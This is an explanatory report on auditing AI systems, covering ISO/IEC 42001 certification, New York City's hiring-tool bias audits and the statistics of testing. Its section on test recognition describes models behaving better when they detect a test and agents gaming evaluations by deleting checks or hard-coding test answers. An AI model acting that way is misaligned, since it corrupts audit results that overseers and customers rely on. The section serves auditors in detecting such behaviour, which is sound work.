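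The firm proposes the scope, but ISO/IEC 42006 requires the scope to include all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The statement of applicability (the firm's list of the controls it uses) must reflect this. The firm could leave out an unrelated chatbot on its website, but not the team that retrains the X-ray model.

If another company labels the training images, that company's internal affairs can stay outside the scope, but the firm's risk assessment has to cover the labelled images it receives, including the risk that some labels are wrong.

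### Calculating the audit time

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 sets the audit time, and certification bodies must use it. The starting point is the number of people involved in the AI system's life cycle. The audit firm Sensiba gives the figures in Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, which attributes them to the standard. Some of them are:

| People | Days for an AI producer | Days for an AI developer, provider or user | Days for a client with several roles |
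|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 16–25 | 7 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |

A producer is responsible for the whole life cycle, from design to deployment. The X-ray firm is one.

The firm has 22 people who work on the software full time. Another eight, mostly in IT support and security, spend half their time on it, which adds the equivalent of four full-time staff. Contractors who check image labels add another four. The total is 30, so the audit takes 8.5 auditor days. If the firm had counted only its 22 full-time staff, the audit would have taken 7 days. If its scope also included AI tools that it uses in its own work, the firm would count as having several roles and the audit would take 11.5 days.

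The certification body then adjusts the figure for factors such as complexity, outsourcing, the number of sites and the risks of the product. It must record the duration and its reasons, and it can't count travel towards the total. If it finds nonconformities, it must add time to evaluate the fixes.

An auditor day is one auditor working for one day, so two auditors could finish in a little over four days, including writing the report. That is a short time to examine 30 people's work, and it limits how many records the auditors can read.

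Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of how much work an audit takes. A team of eight that has AI agents write most of its code may change its models more often than a team of 40, but the table gives its auditors fewer days.

### When the client withholds code or data

Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether the client will withhold any relevant information as confidential or sensitive. ISO/IEC 42006 mentions source code, raw data and records of how well controls work. The body then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that information. If it can't, it must tell the client that the audit will not take place until the two agree on access.

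Whether an auditor can do without material that a firm withholds depends on what the auditor needs it for. Privacy law may prevent the X-ray firm from showing patients' images. The auditor can still check whether the firm records where its data came from, using a catalogue that lists the hospital, date and permission for each batch. But if the firm also refuses to show any record of how it checks the labels, the auditor cannot tell whether those checks happen.

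A firm can give an auditor access without handing over a copy. For example, an engineer could open the source code on the firm's own computer while the auditor chooses which files to look at. A technical expert can help interpret the files if an auditor accompanies the expert. The firm and the certification body must agree on safeguards, and the body must keep what it learns confidential.

If the client refuses access partway through, the lead auditor reports to the client and the certification body that the audit may not meet its objectives. They can change the plan, reduce the scope or stop the audit.

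This is a sensible rule, but outsiders can't see how strictly a certification body applies it. A certificate doesn't have to list material that the auditors didn't see. A customer who cares about the training data should ask the firm whether it withheld anything from the auditors.

### Stage 1: the design

The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors check whether the management system's design could meet the standard and whether the client is ready for stage 2. They talk to senior managers and read the AI policy, the risk and impact assessments, the statement of applicability, and the records of internal audits and management reviews. LRQA, a certification body, says in its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* that its stage 1 visit usually takes two days.

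Auditors can find some problems from the documents alone. For example, the X-ray firm might have written its risk assessment before it began selling the software for use on children. The auditors would report this as an area of concern, which could become a nonconformity in stage 2.

Before going ahead with stage 2, the certification body reviews the stage 1 report and confirms that the stage 2 team has the right skills. It also tells the client which further records the auditors may want. The gap between the stages should give the client time to deal with the concerns raised in stage 1. If the client's organisation changes significantly in the meantime, the auditors may have to repeat some or all of stage 1.

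### Stage 2: the practice

In stage 2 the auditors check whether the organisation does what its documents describe. They must also judge whether the management system is effective and whether the organisation has achieved its own objectives. LRQA's auditors also confirm that the organisation has completed at least one internal audit and one management review.

The auditors begin with an opening meeting, where they go through the plan and explain that they will work from samples. They then gather information, mainly through interviews, observation, and review of documents and records. Information counts as audit evidence only once they have verified it, so they usually need to combine these methods.

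Suppose the X-ray firm requires its clinical safety officer to approve every model change before release. An auditor can check this by asking a release engineer to describe the last change they released and then to show the approval for it. This is better than asking "Do you always get approval?", because the engineer will say yes. A guide from the firm normally accompanies each auditor, so the auditor may have to make sure that the engineer answers, not the guide.

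The auditor can also watch a release to see whether the staff know the procedure and whether the software would let them skip a step. This is weak evidence that they usually follow the procedure, because most people follow the rules while an auditor is watching.

Records show what staff did when no auditor was present, provided the auditor samples from the right list. To check that changes were approved before release, the auditor should pick changes from the release log, which lists everything that went out, and look for the approval of each one. A sample taken from the folder of completed approvals would miss any change that was released without one. The auditor should also check the dates, because an approval signed two days after the release doesn't meet the rule.

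Working backwards from something that went wrong is also useful. ISO/IEC 42006 requires audit teams to be able to trace signs of serious incidents back to the relevant part of the management system. If a hospital complained that the software missed a collapsed lung, the auditor can ask who read the complaint, whether anyone looked for similar cases, and whether the firm updated its risk assessment.

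Auditors can do some of the audit remotely if the certification body has first analysed the risks. The audit plan and the report must show which parts were remote. Remote auditing suits a software firm because most of its records are on computers. But an auditor watching a shared screen sees only what the person at the other end opens.

### What a sample can miss

The X-ray firm made 400 model changes in 2026, and 20 of them skipped the required approval. The auditor doesn't know this and checks n changes at random from the release log. The chance that the sample contains none of the 20 is

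C(380, n) / C(400, n),

which is the number of samples that avoid all 20, divided by the number of possible samples.

For n = 20, this is about 35%, which is the chance that an auditor who does everything right will find 20 approvals for 20 changes and record no problem. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one unapproved change, the auditor has to check 55. At ten minutes each, that takes more than nine hours, over a tenth of the 8.5 days available for the whole audit.

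If a random sample of 20 contains no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than 55 of the 400 changes skipped approval, so the failure rate could still be 13%.

The sample size depends much more on how common the failures are than on how many records there are. If 200 of 4,000 changes skipped approval, the auditor needs to check 58. If only 4 of 400 changes skipped it, the auditor needs to check 211, more than half. Sampling can therefore show whether people generally ignore a rule, but it is a poor way to find rare exceptions. For AI, the rare exceptions may be the ones that matter, such as an urgent change that someone released on a Friday night.

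These figures are valid only if the auditor chooses the records at random, so they don't apply if the client chooses them. An auditor may instead pick the riskiest changes, such as those marked urgent or made just before a complaint. This will often find problems faster, but the auditor can't use the result to estimate the failure rate for all 400 changes.

For some rules, the auditor can check every case instead of a sample. If the release log and the approvals are both in databases, a short program can list every change without an approval. The auditor can then spend time reading a few approvals closely, to see whether the safety officer examined the change or approved it without looking.

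The rules require auditors to tell the client at the closing meeting that they relied on a sample, and to include a disclaimer about this in the report. LRQA also reminds clients that an audit can miss problems.

### Writing a nonconformity

An auditor has to record each nonconformity against a specific requirement, state it clearly and identify the evidence in detail. The auditor must not suggest a cause or a solution. The X-ray firm's auditor, who checked 55 changes, might write:

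> Clause 8.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to control its processes according to its own criteria. Section 3.1 of the firm's release procedure requires the clinical safety officer to approve every model change before release. The firm released model changes without this approval, which is a nonconformity. The auditor randomly selected 55 of the 400 changes in the 2026 release log and found no approval record for changes 112, 207 and 318. On 10 March 2027 the clinical safety officer confirmed that they had not approved these changes.

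Anyone at the firm can look up the three changes and see whether the auditor is right. A bad version of the same finding would be:

> Change management is weak because the engineers are under too much time pressure. The firm should buy a tool that blocks unapproved releases.

This leaves out which requirement the firm failed to meet and how the auditor knows. Time pressure is a guess at the cause, which may instead be that the release system has a separate route for urgent fixes, with no approval step. The firm might buy the tool and leave that route open. The advice also creates a conflict of interest, since the auditor would return next year to judge their own proposed solution.

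Auditors may point out opportunities for improvement, but they are not allowed to record a nonconformity as one. They can be tempted to do so because a suggestion causes much less argument than a nonconformity.

### Major and minor nonconformities

LRQA grades a nonconformity as major if part of the management system is missing or not working, or if the evidence raises significant doubt that the organisation can achieve its policies or meet legal requirements. It grades a nonconformity as minor if the weakness has not significantly affected the system.

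The three unapproved changes could be a minor or a major finding. If one new employee made all three and they had no effect on the software's results, the finding is probably minor. It is major if one of them raised the alert threshold and the software began to miss collapsed lungs, or if nobody approves urgent changes.

For either grade, the client has to analyse the cause and describe a correction and a corrective action. A correction repairs the failure. Here the safety officer would review the three changes, and the firm should also search the other 345, because a failure rate of 3 in 55 suggests around 20 failures in total. A corrective action removes the cause, for instance by adding an approval step to the route for urgent fixes.

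The grade determines what has to happen before the firm can get a certificate. For a minor nonconformity, the certification body must review and accept the firm's plan. For a major one, it must also verify that the firm has carried out the correction and the corrective action. If it can't verify this within six months of the last day of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2 before it can recommend certification.

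Within six months, the firm has to find the cause, change its procedure and then make enough releases under the new procedure for the auditor to see that it works. A firm that spends five months on a new approval system will have only a month of records to show.

### The closing meeting and the decision

At the closing meeting the auditors present their conclusions to the client's managers and say whether they will recommend certification. The managers need to understand each nonconformity, but they don't have to agree with it. If a disagreement remains, the auditors record it and refer it to the certification body. The two sides also agree on a deadline for the client's response.

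The certification body must have people who took no part in the audit decide whether to issue the certificate. This protects against auditors who have grown friendly with the client or don't want to admit that they missed something. The people deciding rely mostly on the audit report, although they can ask for more information. A vague report weakens this protection because they can't tell from "change management is weak" whether the problem is major or minor.

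If the decision is positive, the certificate gives the scope, the expiry date and the version of the statement of applicability that the auditors used. A customer should ask for that version, because the firm may have changed its controls since the audit.

### Surveillance and recertification

The certificate normally lasts three years from the decision. For the X-ray firm, the dates could be:

| Event | Date | Rule |
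|---|---|---|
| Stage 2 ends | 12 March 2027 | The body has until 12 September to verify fixes to any major nonconformity |
| Decision to certify | 3 May 2027 | The three-year cycle begins |
| First surveillance audit | By 3 May 2028 | No more than 12 months after the decision |
| Second surveillance audit | April 2029 | At least one in each calendar year, except the year of recertification |
| Recertification | Before early May 2030 | The body must finish before the certificate expires |

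A surveillance audit doesn't have to cover the whole management system, but it always includes internal audits and management reviews, progress on earlier nonconformities, complaints, and changes to the system. LRQA normally visits every six months, twice as often as the rules require.

If the lead auditor's conclusion is positive, the certificate can continue without a decision by anyone else. A major nonconformity triggers an independent review. At LRQA it also leads to a special visit, normally within three months, and is the first step towards suspension.

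Between visits, clients like the X-ray firm must tell the certification body without delay about anything that could affect their ability to meet the standard, such as a new owner, the loss of key technical staff or a major change in how they work. The body can also audit at short notice, for example after a complaint.

In the third year, the auditors examine the whole system again and review how it performed over the cycle. They may repeat stage 1 if the company or the law has changed a lot. If a major nonconformity is still open when the certificate expires, the certification body can't extend the certificate. It can restore it within six months once the outstanding work is complete. After that, the company needs at least another stage 2 audit.

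### Which AI developers hold the certificate

Several leading developers have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and their scopes differ:

- OpenAI has the broadest description. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, its management system covers its consumer and business AI products and models, in its roles as producer and provider. However, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of which products fall under which standards, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.
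- Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025, without describing the scope. In a support article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, Anthropic lists the certificate among its credentials.
- Google's certificate covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*.
- Microsoft's covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, as Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* explains. Microsoft announced a separate certification for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot.
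- Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced a certificate in November 2024 for four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. It completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings, reports Patil, in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*.
- IBM obtained a certificate for its Granite models in under three months, with no nonconformities.

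The same certification body, Schellman, certified Anthropic, AWS and IBM.

Most of these descriptions list products, although the auditors examined the management system behind the products. A buyer should read the certificate itself to see which activities it covers. For a language model, the buyer should especially check whether the scope includes the teams that train it or only those that run the finished service.

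A certificate can also cover a company that builds on other developers' models. A-LIGN (2025) certified the management system of Automation Anywhere, a maker of automation software, for products that use its own models and outside ones, including models from Azure OpenAI and AWS Bedrock. The auditors looked at how Automation Anywhere manages its use of the outside models, but didn't certify the models themselves.

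An audit with no findings is hard to interpret. The company may have prepared well, the auditors' sample may have happened to miss problems, or the auditors may not have been very demanding. A customer could learn more from the audit report, which Microsoft makes available through its Service Trust Portal.

### Procedures and behaviour

The auditors check procedures, but customers care about what the AI system does. A radiologist couldn't tell from even a perfect audit result how many collapsed lungs the X-ray firm's software misses.

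The usual reply is that procedures are the only thing that lasts long enough to certify. If the firm releases a new version every three weeks, it will release about 50 during the life of one certificate. If an outside laboratory spends two months testing version 3.2, the hospitals will already be using version 3.4 or 3.5 when it publishes its results. An audit of the release procedure gives some reason to expect that the firm will test version 3.5 too, and next year's auditors can check whether it did.

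This reply is right about future versions, but it works only for failures that the procedures cover. A chatbot developer could follow its release procedure perfectly and still release a model that encourages users' delusions, because nobody had thought to test for that.

An audit can also be less superficial than the objection suggests. Because the auditors must determine whether the organisation achieved its objectives, they can ask for results. If the X-ray firm aims to detect at least 90% of collapsed lungs in every version, the auditors can ask for the test report on each version they sample. They could not measure an objective such as being "a trusted leader in responsible AI". A customer who wants to know how much an audit reveals about the AI's behaviour should ask to see the objectives.

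The certificate alone is weak evidence that a company's AI performs well. EY CertifyPoint, which certified Google to ISO 9001, the quality management standard, states on the certificate that it is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation. The announcements by Anthropic and Patil don't compare errors or incidents before and after certification.

Even if certified companies had fewer incidents, this wouldn't show that certification was the reason, because well-run companies find it easier to get a certificate and may be more likely to apply. A fair study would follow similar companies for several years, as some became certified and others didn't, and count failures the same way for all of them. ISO/IEC 42001 certification is still new. AWS announced its certificate in November 2024, and *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*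 (Manfra, 2024) announced Google Cloud's in December, so neither company has finished its first three-year certification cycle.

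## How to test the system itself during an audit

To find out how an AI system behaves, an auditor has to run it, or collect records of what it did, and measure the results. DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a guide from the UK's technology ministry, uses the term "performance testing" for checking a system against numerical requirements set beforehand. The X-ray software's 90% sensitivity requirement is an example. New York City's law on hiring software, the best-known legal example, only partly fits this definition because it specifies what the auditor must calculate but not what result is good enough.

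### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows employers to use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The law defines this audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor, who must test whether the tool affects people differently by sex, race or ethnicity. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The audit doesn't have to consider age or disability, or whether the people the tool picks do the job well.

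New York City's law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily. *The Rules of the City of New York* list three ways of doing so: considering nothing but the tool's output, giving the output more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same software doesn't. For example, an employer that gives the software's score a weight of 30% and a recruiter's rating 40% doesn't need one, as long as it never uses the score to overrule the recruiter.

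An auditor isn't independent if they helped develop, distribute or use the tool. They also can't work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The vendor may still arrange the audit. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, but its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that auditors don't need DCWP's approval. Nobody has to confirm beforehand that an auditor is competent, as accreditation does in other fields.

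The auditor normally works from historical data, records of how the tool rated real applicants. An employer with too few records can use data from other employers or specially made test data, for which DCWP has set no requirements. The employer can rely on an audit of other employers' data only if it contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time.

The auditor isn't allowed to guess an applicant's race or sex, for example from their name. This is a serious limitation because many applicants don't give the information. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied 3.4 million applicants to jobs that used one vendor's tools, and only 40% had stated their race. If the people who answer differ from those who don't, the audit's figures will be inaccurate. But the employer must publish how many people the auditor left out for this reason,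 along with the date of the audit, the source of the data and the results for each group.

### Computing the impact ratio

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool selects 120 of 400 men and 66 of 300 women. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.22 ÷ 0.30 = 0.73. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate.

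However, 700 applicants are only a sample of the people the tool will judge. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is to take the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√((1 − 0.22)/66 + (1 − 0.30)/120) = 0.133.

The 95% interval runs from 0.73 × e^(−1.96 × 0.133) to 0.73 × e^(1.96 × 0.133), or about 0.57 to 0.95. This range includes 0.8, so the data don't show whether the tool's underlying ratio is below 0.8.

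The data do suggest that the tool selects men and women at different rates, because the interval excludes 1. Bommasani and colleagues check for this with a z-test, which divides the gap between the two rates by the gap one would typically see by chance:

z = (0.30 − 0.22) / √(p(1 − p)(1/400 + 1/300)) = 2.37,

where p is the overall selection rate, 186/700. They count a result as adverse impact if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96, so this tool would qualify. An auditor who reports only "0.73, adverse impact" is following a common convention, but should add the interval so that readers can see how uncertain the 0.73 is.

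More data would narrow the interval, but it takes a lot. With 4,000 men, 3,000 women and the same selection rates, the interval would be 0.675 to 0.796, with its upper end only just below the benchmark. The positions that Bommasani and colleagues studied, mostly at very large companies, received an average of 2,404 applications each. New York doesn't require an interval or a significance test.

Small groups make the problem worse. The auditor has to calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, which gives 14 combined groups. In an example from New York City's rules, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". One of the two top-scoring groups is four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom scored above the median. If one of those three had not scored above the median, the group's ratio would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.67. An auditor may leave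 out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but four people are 2.4% of 168, so the auditor has to include this group.

Readers of a published audit should also check that its tables agree. In a larger example in the same rules, the table by race lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204, for a ratio of 0.97. The table by race and sex lists 395 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 172, which would give a ratio of about 0.84. The applicants are fictional, but the same mistake in a real audit could hide a substantial gap.

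For **tools that give scores**, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, then compares those shares. This can miss differences that matter to applicants. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, two groups might be equally likely to beat the median while one group rarely reaches the top 5%. The city's requirements are a minimum, so a careful auditor can also calculate the ratio at the employer's real cut-off.

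### How pooled data can hide a problem

The city lets auditors combine data from several employers, even if those employers hired for different kinds of job. Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men for one job, and 50 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men for another. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.6 in each job, but 1 in the pooled data.

Bommasani and colleagues found that pooling data hid real differences. Their data came from pymetrics, a company that has applicants play online games and recommends some of them to employers. The data covered 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Earlier research by pymetrics had also found nothing of concern in the pooled figures.

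The results were worse when broken down by position. Among the 772 positions with enough data, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The 10.6% is corrected for the number of tests, because testing hundreds of positions will flag some by chance. Without the correction, the figure is 17.6%.

An auditor should therefore report results for each job as well as the pooled ratio. The intervals for single jobs will be wider, and for small employers they may be too wide to be useful.

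### A test without a passing score

DCWP states that Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to do anything in response to the results. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The employer could still be breaking laws against discrimination, and the published ratio might help someone sue, which gives employers with bad results a good reason not to publish them.

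The legal status of the 0.8 benchmark is also in doubt. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has used for decades. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The EEOC has proposed to rescind them, and National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

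Employment experts quoted in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) advised employers to keep analysing adverse impact anyway. New York City requires employers to do the calculation whatever happens to the federal benchmark.

### How well the law has worked

Five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for evidence of compliance, as a job seeker might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13.

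The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that the law didn't cover how they used it. Others may have posted the report where the students couldn't find it, or sent notices by email, which the law allows. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the rest are violating the law.

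By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 public reports covering 116 audits. Nearly all of these audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or vendors may adjust them to clear that benchmark, but employers with worse results may also have decided not to publish. The maximum fine for not publishing is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Because employers chose whether to publish, the reports can't show how common bias is in hiring tools.

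The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement for the period July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

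The staff also rechecked 32 companies whose published audits DCWP had reviewed. DCWP had found one violation, but the staff found at least 17 potential ones, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies posted the results. The comparison included only companies that had published audits, so it can't show how many others should have published one but didn't.

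DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes how DCWP has gained money, staff and a data analysis division under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official who became commissioner in 2026. Algorithmic decisions are one of Levine's early priorities.

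New York's required calculation is easy to check, but it achieves little if employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit. Legislators elsewhere could require a public register of every hiring tool in use, including those that employers consider exempt, so that outsiders can see whose audits are missing.

### What a run of tests without failures shows

Some requirements concern failures that should almost never happen. Suppose an airline wants to show that its customer service chatbot gives the wrong refund rule in fewer than 1% of conversations. The auditor must work out how many error-free test conversations are enough to support that claim.

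If a chatbot fails with probability p in each conversation, the probability that it has no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 299, this is 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495. A chatbot that fails 1% of the time or more therefore has less than a 5% chance of having no failures in 299 conversations. If the auditor observes this result, they can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

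| Claim at 95% confidence | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5% failures | 59 |
| Fewer than 1% failures | 299 |
| Fewer than 0.1% failures | 2,995 |
| Fewer than 0.01% failures | 29,956 |

Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick approximation. Testing alone can't support a claim such as "fewer than one failure in a billion", because the auditor would need about 3 billion tests. A proof can cover every input, if someone can write the requirement as mathematics.

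Good systems often fail this test. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 299 conversations. The auditor can make this less likely by running 473 conversations and allowing one failure, which supports the same claim, but has to choose that rule before starting.

The result depends on several conditions, and testers often break them:

- **The tests must be independent.** If the auditor writes 10 questions and has a language model rephrase each one 30 times, the 300 tests tell them little more than the original 10.
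- **The tests must resemble real use.** The airline could draw them at random from last month's conversations. The result then applies to conversations like last month's, which may include few about a volcanic eruption that grounds flights.
- **The auditor has to recognise failures.** If an automated grader misses one failure in five, 299 clean results show only that the failure rate is below 1.25%.
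- **The system must stay the same.** A new model or new instructions for the chatbot can change the failure rate.

Random sampling is also a poor way to measure resistance to deliberate attacks, because an attacker looks for the inputs that work. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time, someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer. For misuse, a better measure is how much time and skill an expert needs to break the safeguards. An auditor can report, for example, that four specialists spent 100 hours each and found two ways to bypass them.

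### What access the auditor needs

An auditor can measure a chatbot's refund errors just by sending it queries. Finding out why it makes those errors, or whether it has a rare and dangerous flaw, usually requires more access to the system. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|
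| Queries only | Measure error rates, and change one detail at a time, such as the name on a CV | Flaws that only unusual inputs trigger, and the causes of errors |
| The model's internals | Use the parameters to search for inputs that cause failures, and retrain a copy to see which abilities its safeguards hide | Poor decisions in development, and how people use the system |
| Documents and staff | Trace the training data, read the developer's unpublished test results and ask why it dismissed a warning | Failures that nobody at the company noticed |
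| Records of real use | Count what happened to real users | Problems that have not occurred yet |

Under New York City's Local Law 144, the auditor often gets little more than a table of past results. The employer usually leases the tool, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor normally has access to the vendor's software and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

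The studies of pymetrics show how the type of access can affect what an audit finds. Researchers funded by pymetrics inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company had trained them to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues examined records of real use and found adverse impact in about a tenth of positions. Both findings can be true, because a model that treats groups equally in its training data may not do so among later applicants.

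Bommasani and colleagues also used the stored game results to calculate how each applicant would have fared in every position. Each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one model. Yet of the applicants who actually applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, more than chance would explain. An auditor working for a single employer could not have discovered this pattern.

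Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. A stolen copy of a leading model's parameters could be worth billions of dollars, and application records contain personal data. But an auditor can examine a model without taking a copy away:

- The auditor works at the developer's office on a computer with no internet connection.
- The auditor sends test programs to a secure system that holds the model, which returns only the kinds of result that both sides have agreed on.
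- The developer runs the auditor's tests while the auditor watches. This is the weakest option, because the developer could run them on a different model.

In each case the auditor should confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. They can send the same questions to both, with any randomness switched off, and compare the answers.

The contract matters as much as the technology, because an auditor who needs the developer's permission to publish has much less power. Under its agreement with Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics couldn't edit, restrict or veto their research. In return, the researchers agreed to keep certain company information confidential, and their access ended on a fixed date.

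### Auditing general-purpose models

A hiring tool does one job, so an auditor can list the outcomes that matter. But people use a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT for tasks ranging from homework to running a company's computers, and no single pass mark can cover them all.

One solution is to test each application separately. In February 2025 Singapore launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit, ran the pilot with its parent, a government agency. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives two reasons for testing whole applications. The acceptable error rate depends on the use, and is lower for a clinic than for a customer service chatbot. An application also connects the model to other data and software, which creates more ways for it to fail.

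EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, reports that the pilot's organisers concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. This limits how cheap such testing can become, at least until AI systems are better at judging each other's work. The organisers also produced voluntary guidelines. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, a draft covered four risks: false statements, undesirable content, data leaks and attacks by users. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes the pilot's longer-running successor, which began in July 2025.

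Testing applications one at a time is a poor way to find dangers that come from the model itself, such as an ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A company that builds a refund chatbot has neither the expertise nor the access to look for these dangers, so somebody has to audit the model's developer.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for such audits. The levels rise from limited to very high assurance, and auditors get more access and examine more at each one. They recommend level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal. The California and New York laws on advanced AI don't require companies to hire outside auditors, so the proposal relies largely on voluntary adoption for now. In an interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss how the top level could be rigorous enough to verify compliance with an international treaty.

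Grading audits this way would help readers, who can't easily tell a two-week test through a public interface from a six-month investigation. But the level describes only how thorough the audit was. A level 3 audit could find that a model is dangerous, and a company that advertised only "audited to level 3" would be hiding that finding, which matters more than the level.

### When a model recognises a test or cheats

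Rozenshtein and Brundage also discuss the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker that sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over. An AI developer could deliberately do something similar. A model can also behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because test questions often look artificial and capable models have learned a lot about how people test AI.

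Even if a model recognises only some of its tests, it can make an audit's statistics misleading. Suppose a model makes a serious error in 5% of real conversations. If it behaves the same way in tests, its chance of getting through 299 of them without a serious error is about 1 in 5 million. Now suppose it recognises 90% of the tests and makes no errors in those. Its failure rate in the tests drops to 0.5%, and its chance of a clean run rises to 22%. After a clean run, the auditor would report a failure rate below 1% for a model whose real rate is 5%.

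An auditor can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by running two versions of the same test. One is obviously artificial, and the other copies the length, spelling mistakes and irrelevant details of real messages. If the model fails twice in 1,000 artificial conversations and 20 times in 1,000 realistic ones, the artificial tests are misleading. If the failure rates match, the model may treat both versions alike, or it may recognise both as tests.

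Records of real use are the best check, since they contain no test for the model to recognise. The auditor can sample recent conversations, with personal details removed, and count the failures. This works for refund errors but not for harms too serious to wait for. For those, an auditor with access to the model's internals can look for signs that it has recognised a test, try to suppress them and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Such methods are still experimental, and a negative result may only mean that the auditor looked in the wrong place.

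A model can also cheat by getting a good score without doing the task. An AI agent told to repair a program until it passes ten automatic checks might delete the checks, or write code that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the expected answers. An agent with internet access might find the solutions online. A model may also have seen the questions during training, and can then score well from memory.

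The auditor can prevent some of this by writing new questions, keeping them secret and blocking internet access. A second set of checks, stored where the agent can't read or change them, will expose a program that passes only the ten checks the agent can see.

The auditor should also read the agent's log, especially when it succeeded unusually quickly. If the agent cheated in 30 of 200 tasks and solved another 150 honestly, its score is 75%, not 90%. The report should list the 30 cheated tasks separately, because a customer who plans to let the agent work unsupervised needs to know how often it cheats.

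## How certification marks are granted, used and withdrawn

Few customers read audit reports, but many notice a certification mark on a box or a website. The mark lets them benefit from weeks of testing without knowing the details. This only works if somebody controls who can use the mark and stops its use on products that no longer meet the standard.

### The BSI Kitemark

BSI registered its Kitemark on 12 June 1903, according to BSI's *Six things you may not know about the Kitemark*. The kite shape is made up of the letters B, S and V, for "British", "Standard" and "Verification". The mark first covered tramway rails, which standardisation had reduced from 75 sizes to 5.

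The parent company, the British Standards Institution, owns the mark, and a subsidiary licenses it to manufacturers and service providers. BSI's *Kitemark Terms and Conditions* (2013) set out what a company has to do. For a maker of smoke alarms, the steps would be:

1. BSI assesses the maker's management system, normally against the quality standard ISO 9001.
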